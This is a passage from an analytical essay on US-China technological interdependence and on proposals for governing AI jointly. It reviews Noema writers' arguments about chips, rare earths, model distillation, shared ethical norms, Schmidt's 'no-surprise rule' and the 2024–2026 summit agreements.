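Feffer predicts that China will make its own chips before America can get its own minerals. The part about America is plausible. At best, the United States will meet half its need for rare earths by 2028, and it makes less than 1 percent of the most powerful magnets. Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence on China for longer. After China cut off Japan's supply of rare earths in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer, paid for research into recycling and substitutes, and built stockpiles. Zhang points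 out that more than a decade later, Japan still bought over 70 percent of its rare earths from China.

The Chinese half is less certain. Feffer writes that DeepSeek built its celebrated model of January 2025 with Chinese chips, but DeepSeek's own technical report on the underlying model lists Nvidia's H800. China has made real progress since then. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. But training a new model is more demanding than answering users' requests with a finished one, and Beijing let companies buy H200s to relieve a bottleneck in training. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's, so China's independence in chips looks years away too.

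Full separation would also be expensive. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, puts the American loss from a sharp decoupling at more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade, and recommends decoupling only selectively. Investors seem to agree that the ties are worth keeping. In *Think the United States and China Are Decoupling?*, Hu (2026) observes that each round of tariffs and controls has come with more investment linking the two economies. Gardels was right that interdependence is hard to undo, but there is much weaker evidence that the two governments have come to accept it.

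### Models are harder to separate than chips

Gardels writes about goods that a government can stop at a border, but AI models can't be stopped the same way. In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, García-Herrero (2026) argues that the two countries can separate their hardware but not their software. Officials can count chips and hold them back, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Distillation (training on a stronger model's output) leaves almost no trace.

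On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese companies. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, from Reuters, quotes an American official who says Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

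If the accusation is right, Chinese developers depend on American models in a way that Washington wants to stop but can't easily. This is a form of interdependence, but not the mutually profitable one Gardels had in mind, because the American companies don't agree to the exchange.

On October 16 China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft would cover companies that install restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners who use them through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source releases. Because of these exceptions, the draft would do little to separate the two countries' models for now, but it would give Beijing a legal means of withholding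 future ones.

Gardels's prediction that each country would change the other is coming true in an unfriendly way. China has adopted American methods of controlling exports, and the United States now invests state money in industry, which it used to criticize China for doing. The Pentagon, for example, has put money into the company that runs America's main rare earth mine.

### Has Gardels changed his mind?

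Six years before *Stubborn Interdependence*, Gardels wrote in *The Digital Curtain Descends* that "the decoupling that the White House hawks yearn for is now underway". This was in May 2019, a week after Washington banned exports of American technology to Huawei. China had started the decoupling by shutting out Google and Facebook. Gardels considered a break in digital technology more or less inevitable because data and AI were at the center of the political conflict and were not ordinary goods "like machine tools or steel". Gardels wrote that both countries might survive decoupling in trade and technology, but that the world would not survive it on climate change.

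By 2025 Gardels was describing advanced chips as goods that countries trade for minerals, to the benefit of both. The rare earth cutoff probably explains much of this change of view. The 2019 editorial quotes a speech Xi had just given in Jiangxi province about embarking on a "new Long March". Xi also toured a rare earth magnet factory on that trip, which many observers took as a warning to Washington, but Gardels didn't mention the visit.

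The latest editorials lean back toward separation, at least in politics. *Why China Will Rule AI* treats the two systems as opposites, and after the Shenzhen summit Gardels described a world of "spheres of influence accommodating each other". This doesn't contradict the 2025 editorial outright, since countries can keep to their own spheres and still trade. But Gardels wrote then that the new Cold War was "not a confrontation of separate spheres" and expected the two powers to transform each other, which powers that merely accommodate each other need not do.

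## Can the two countries govern AI together?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in military decisions. They have announced no limit on what either may build and no way to check what the other is doing. Noema's writers hoped for more. Gabbott wanted common ethical rules, Schmidt wanted a few security arrangements, and Gardels wanted a new idea of what foreign policy is for.

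### Gabbott's case for common rules

Gabbott takes her argument from *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), a paper by ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues that she thought had received too little attention. The paper drew on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions and from the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, Noema's publisher. Gabbott doesn't mention the institute's involvement.

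Her first argument is that scholars can talk when governments can't. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite research on "epistemic communities", networks of experts who share an understanding of a problem. One helped the Cold War powers cooperate on nuclear arms control, and another helped countries coordinate policies to protect the ozone layer. In the interview, ÓhÉigeartaigh also cited the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met throughout the Cold War.

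AI researchers in the two countries also tend to work together. According to Stanford's 2022 AI Index, Americans and Chinese wrote more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. But Gabbott admits that political tension has reduced the number of these papers. In a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, more than 42 percent of those of Chinese descent in the United States felt that the government was racially profiling them.

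Gabbott also argues that the two countries' values overlap, and gives privacy as an example. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a "pseudo-official" group of technology companies and research organizations, tells developers to collect personal information only when this is lawful and necessary, and to guard against leaks. In 2019 the Chinese government reportedly banned more than 100 apps for violating users' privacy, though many Westerners assume that it lets companies collect whatever personal data they like. The United States has no federal law that protects all types of personal data.

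She finds similar agreement on fairness and dignity. The Chinese alliance tells developers not to make things worse for people who are already at a disadvantage. The AI Bill of Rights that the White House drafted asks for "proactive and continuous measures" against discrimination by algorithms. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for human "privacy, dignity, freedom and rights".

The privacy comparison is weaker than it looks because the alliance's guidelines and the app bans restrict what companies may do with personal data, while critics of China worry mainly about what the state does with it.

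Her third argument is that countries can agree on a rule without agreeing on the reasons for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues draw here on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people who disagree about principles still agree on a specific case, and the philosopher John Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which groups support the same norm for different reasons. For example, Buddhism and most Western philosophies disagree about how important human beings are in the cosmos, but both can support human rights.

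Gabbott applies this to the Confucian value of harmony, often understood as a person's moral duty to help their community flourish. The researcher Sarah Bosscha told her that Europe differed most from China in lacking an equivalent. A Confucian sees a person first as a member of a family, which can conflict with the Western emphasis on the individual. But Joseph Chan of the University of Hong Kong argues that Confucianism can support human rights, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes "duties to the community".

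One critic objects that norms with so many different justifications may become too thin to mean anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is stronger when several traditions each have good reasons to support it. They cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons to show that countries can reach practical agreements without sharing an ethical theory. But no country that has nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, so it is a poor model for an agreement between the two leading AI powers.

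Gabbott blames much of the mistrust on misunderstandings, such as the one over the translation of China's 2017 AI plan. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give social credit as another example. Several scholars describe it as a set of separate platforms, with financial institutions issuing most of the scores, but many Westerners imagine a single system that scores all 1.4 billion Chinese citizens. Chinese scholars at the workshop said that people in China tend to judge the West by the United States alone and overlook Europe's different approach to privacy.

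ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues expect that even with better translations, deep disagreements would remain about the individual, society and the state, and about how closely civilian and military work should mix.

### Do shared words bind anyone?

Gabbott herself gives the best counterexample when, right after quoting the Beijing AI Principles on dignity and freedom, she concedes that China uses AI and surveillance technology against minorities. She says the commitment is therefore "far from full implementation", which is putting it mildly. A country can endorse these principles while its government tracks Uyghurs with AI, so the same words in an American document are little evidence of how either government will behave. Neither the alliance's guidelines nor the AI Bill of Rights has the force of law.

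The same words can also mean different things in different cultures. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), many participants complained that popular AI ethics frameworks don't work in other cultures because they rest on one culture's assumptions about harm and fairness. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that making powerful countries and companies follow an agreed framework would be "far from straightforward", and they leave the barriers to enforcement for later research.

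Mark Esposito, a professor of technology policy, explains in the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* why an AI agreement would be hard to enforce. Talks on AI could turn out like nuclear arms control, which began with vague conversations and ended in treaties each side could verify. Or they could turn out like the long talks on rules for cyberspace, which produced a shared vocabulary but few shared limits. Esposito points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way inspectors could count nuclear weapons, and that an agreement nobody can verify is unlikely to survive strategic pressure.

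This is mostly right, although outsiders can roughly count the hardware, as Epoch AI did at China's Horinger data center. But a satellite picture doesn't show what the computers are training. An agreement to limit the size of data centers would be much easier to check than a promise to build fair or harmless models.

### Schmidt's no-surprise rule

Schmidt became involved through Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and went with him on Kissinger's last visit to China. Kissinger wanted Xi to approve a high-level group on the promise and dangers of AI, and the meetings continued after Kissinger's death. They are a track-two dialogue, in which scholars, former officials or other private citizens talk outside official diplomacy. In May 2024 Schmidt told Gardels that the two sides were still "speaking in generalities" and that actual treaties would be very difficult to get. His own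 conversations with the Chinese were mostly about biological and cyber threats.

His main proposal was a "no-surprise rule", under which a country about to train something completely new at the frontier of AI would have to tell the other. He compared this with missile launches, which the nuclear powers track and acknowledge so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. He also wanted agreements on the safety of powerful training runs, and cited the four biosafety levels that laboratories use to contain dangerous germs.

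Gardels likened the no-surprise rule to the Open Skies arrangement between the United States and the Soviet Union. That precedent is less encouraging than he intended, because the Soviet Union rejected President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal in 1955, and Russia signed a treaty only in 1992, after the Cold War.

The missile comparison is also flawed because a country could train a new model in secret, whereas satellites and radar can detect a launch even if nobody announces it. Announcing a training run might also make the rival hurry. Schmidt's approach to checking models was to "trust, but verify". Private companies would use AI to examine other AI, because people can't think of every question to ask a new model. But he proposed this for the West and did not explain who would inspect a Chinese laboratory.

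Schmidt would consider shutting a system down when AI agents start to communicate and act in ways that people can't understand, perhaps in a language of their own. He called this "the limit, in my view" and expected such agents within five years. When Gardels asked how and when to pull the plug, Schmidt talked about Western safety institutes instead. Later he said that agents interacting with one another, and AI that improves itself, pose threats "which we're not ready to talk to anybody about" because nobody understands them, so they were not yet a subject for talks with China.

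Schmidt asks much less of Beijing than Gabbott does. Her rules would protect people from their own governments and companies, so China would have to change how it treats its minorities. Schmidt wants cooperation where both governments would otherwise suffer. He mentions the use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs, but only to show that people can misuse any invention.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues give the narrow approach some support. They write that every culture values safety and security, so agreements to avoid threats "may be an easier starting point". *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives the most detailed version. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, would begin with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organize the teams that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The two sides would not share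 their exact methods for getting sensitive information out of a model, or specialized knowledge in fields such as biology.

Such talks have become more realistic since 2024. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. The similarity also supports Gabbott's case for scientific exchange, since researchers in the two countries now have comparable results to discuss.

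An obvious weakness of the narrow approach is that two governments could cooperate perfectly in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and still use AI to oppress their own citizens. Schmidt may also have overestimated how many fears they share. He was sure that the Chinese worried as he did about the misuse of open-source models, but Beijing's draft export controls of October 2026 would give open-source releases simpler licensing.

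### Planetary politics and spheres of influence

Gardels's magazine has a more philosophical argument for cooperation, which began with the climate. In the introduction to the fall 2025 issue, the Berggruen Institute's *Noema VI* (2025), the magazine's editors argue that climate change requires a new definition of realism in foreign policy. They want to replace the old "realpolitik", which secures the interests of nations against one another, with a "Gaiapolitik" that secures "a livable biosphere for all". On this view, cooperation is the realistic policy because no country can be safe on a planet that no longer supports it.

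Gardels extended the argument to AI in August 2026. In the introduction to the next issue, he writes that AI, genetic engineering and synthetic biology are raising basic questions about humanity's origins and destiny while the climate crisis threatens its survival. He thinks it may be time for a "synchronous global rethink". His model is the period from about 800 to 200 BCE that the philosopher Karl Jaspers called the Axial Age, when Confucianism, Buddhism and the teachings of the Hebrew prophets emerged.

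The planetary argument suits climate change better than AI. Greenhouse gases warm the planet no matter who emits them, but a powerful AI may give its owner an advantage over everyone else, which is why governments compete for it. In the 2025 introduction, computing is part of the remedy for climate change. Satellites, sensors and cloud computing revealed the problem, and the editors hope that human, machine and "Earth intelligence" might one day merge to restore the ecological balance. The Axial Age is also a strange model for two governments trying to act quickly, because its thinkers didn't negotiate with one another and the process took about six centuries.

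The planetary argument works better for a narrower danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a contagious biological weapon, the disease would spread across borders much as pollution does. This danger is among the subjects Schmidt was already discussing with the Chinese.

Noema's editors conceded in 2025 that politics was moving the other way, toward a world like that of the 19th century, when the great powers carved out exclusive domains. They recalled that this had led to world wars. A year later, Gardels described the change as complete. In his essay on the Shenzhen summit, he argues that pundits who dismissed it as a photo opportunity missed the importance of its symbolism, which displayed a world where spheres of influence had replaced the rules-based order.

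In his account of Shenzhen, he mentions AI in one passing sentence, calling the city "the center of gravity of China's AI battle with the United States". He describes AI there as a contest and does not suggest that the two countries might govern it together. The essay is about the balance of power and its history.

*Shenzhen Is Not Yalta* (Sun, 2026) refers to the Yalta conference of 1945, where the leaders of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union planned the postwar order. Sun thinks the comparison could be misleading because the leaders at Yalta represented wartime allies.

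Gardels may still be right about spheres of influence, which would leave room for some cooperation on AI. Two powers that accept each other's spheres could easily agree to set up a hotline or keep weapons from terrorists. They would be much less likely to accept common rules on how each treats its own people, or to give smaller countries a say. Gabbott insisted that any real settlement must include Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America, because poorer countries were likely to bear most of the burden of AI.

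### What the governments agreed

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, a week before Noema published Schmidt's interview. According to Singer, the talks failed because the two sides had come to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The Americans knew that China wanted chips and didn't want to supply them, so misunderstanding explains little of the failure.

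The governments did better that November in Lima, where Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a good example of Gabbott's third argument, because the two leaders agreed on a specific rule without settling any philosophical differences. It was probably also an easy promise to make, since neither government had shown much desire to give a machine that decision.

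Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written by three research assistants at the Shanghai university, gives a Chinese account of these talks. It describes the Geneva meeting, which Singer considers a failure, as "in-depth, professional, and constructive". It says the dialogue stalled after Trump returned to office in 2025, when nobody scheduled a second round.

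Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. The Fudan researchers agree that this is a shared interest, but they distrust Bessent's plan to put "U.S. values" into AI practices and then "roll those out to the world". Neither government published a full agenda. Esposito recounts that when a reporter asked Trump whether the risks discussed were biological, nuclear or cyber, he answered, "Could be, yeah."

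The Fudan researchers also call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. That is close to the position China took in Geneva. But Singer thinks Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for promises about safety. If these views reflect those of the two governments, the talks can make progress only on subjects unrelated to chips.

At their next summit, in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War's red telephone. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. China's statement on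 the summit was one page long, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, a week before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

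In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi extended the idea behind the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other military decisions. Bessent's account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), leaves the scope uncertain. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would allow a general to approve an attack and then leave drones to choose their own targets. Even a vague agreement addresses a real danger, though. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues warned in 2020 that automated weapons could escalate a conflict faster than people could intervene.

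The leaders still disagreed sharply on wider rules. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position sounds more cooperative, but he risked little by calling for rules that Trump had already refused.

These agreements are closer to Schmidt's proposals than to Gabbott's, but weaker than Schmidt wanted. The no-surprise rule would have required a country to give warning before training a new kind of model, whereas the countries may not use an incident channel until something has gone wrong. Sharing test methods resembles Singer's plan. The announced terms don't cover privacy or discrimination.

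Scholars also appear to have had a smaller role than Gabbott had hoped. The Treasury secretary led the American side, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes September's preparatory talks on AI as part of trade consultations. Track-two meetings like Schmidt's may have helped prepare for the official talks, but it is hard to tell from outside.

Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the working-level contacts agreed in September could make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy alone. They might, but the Geneva dialogue was also a working-level contact, and it lapsed after one meeting when the American president changed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
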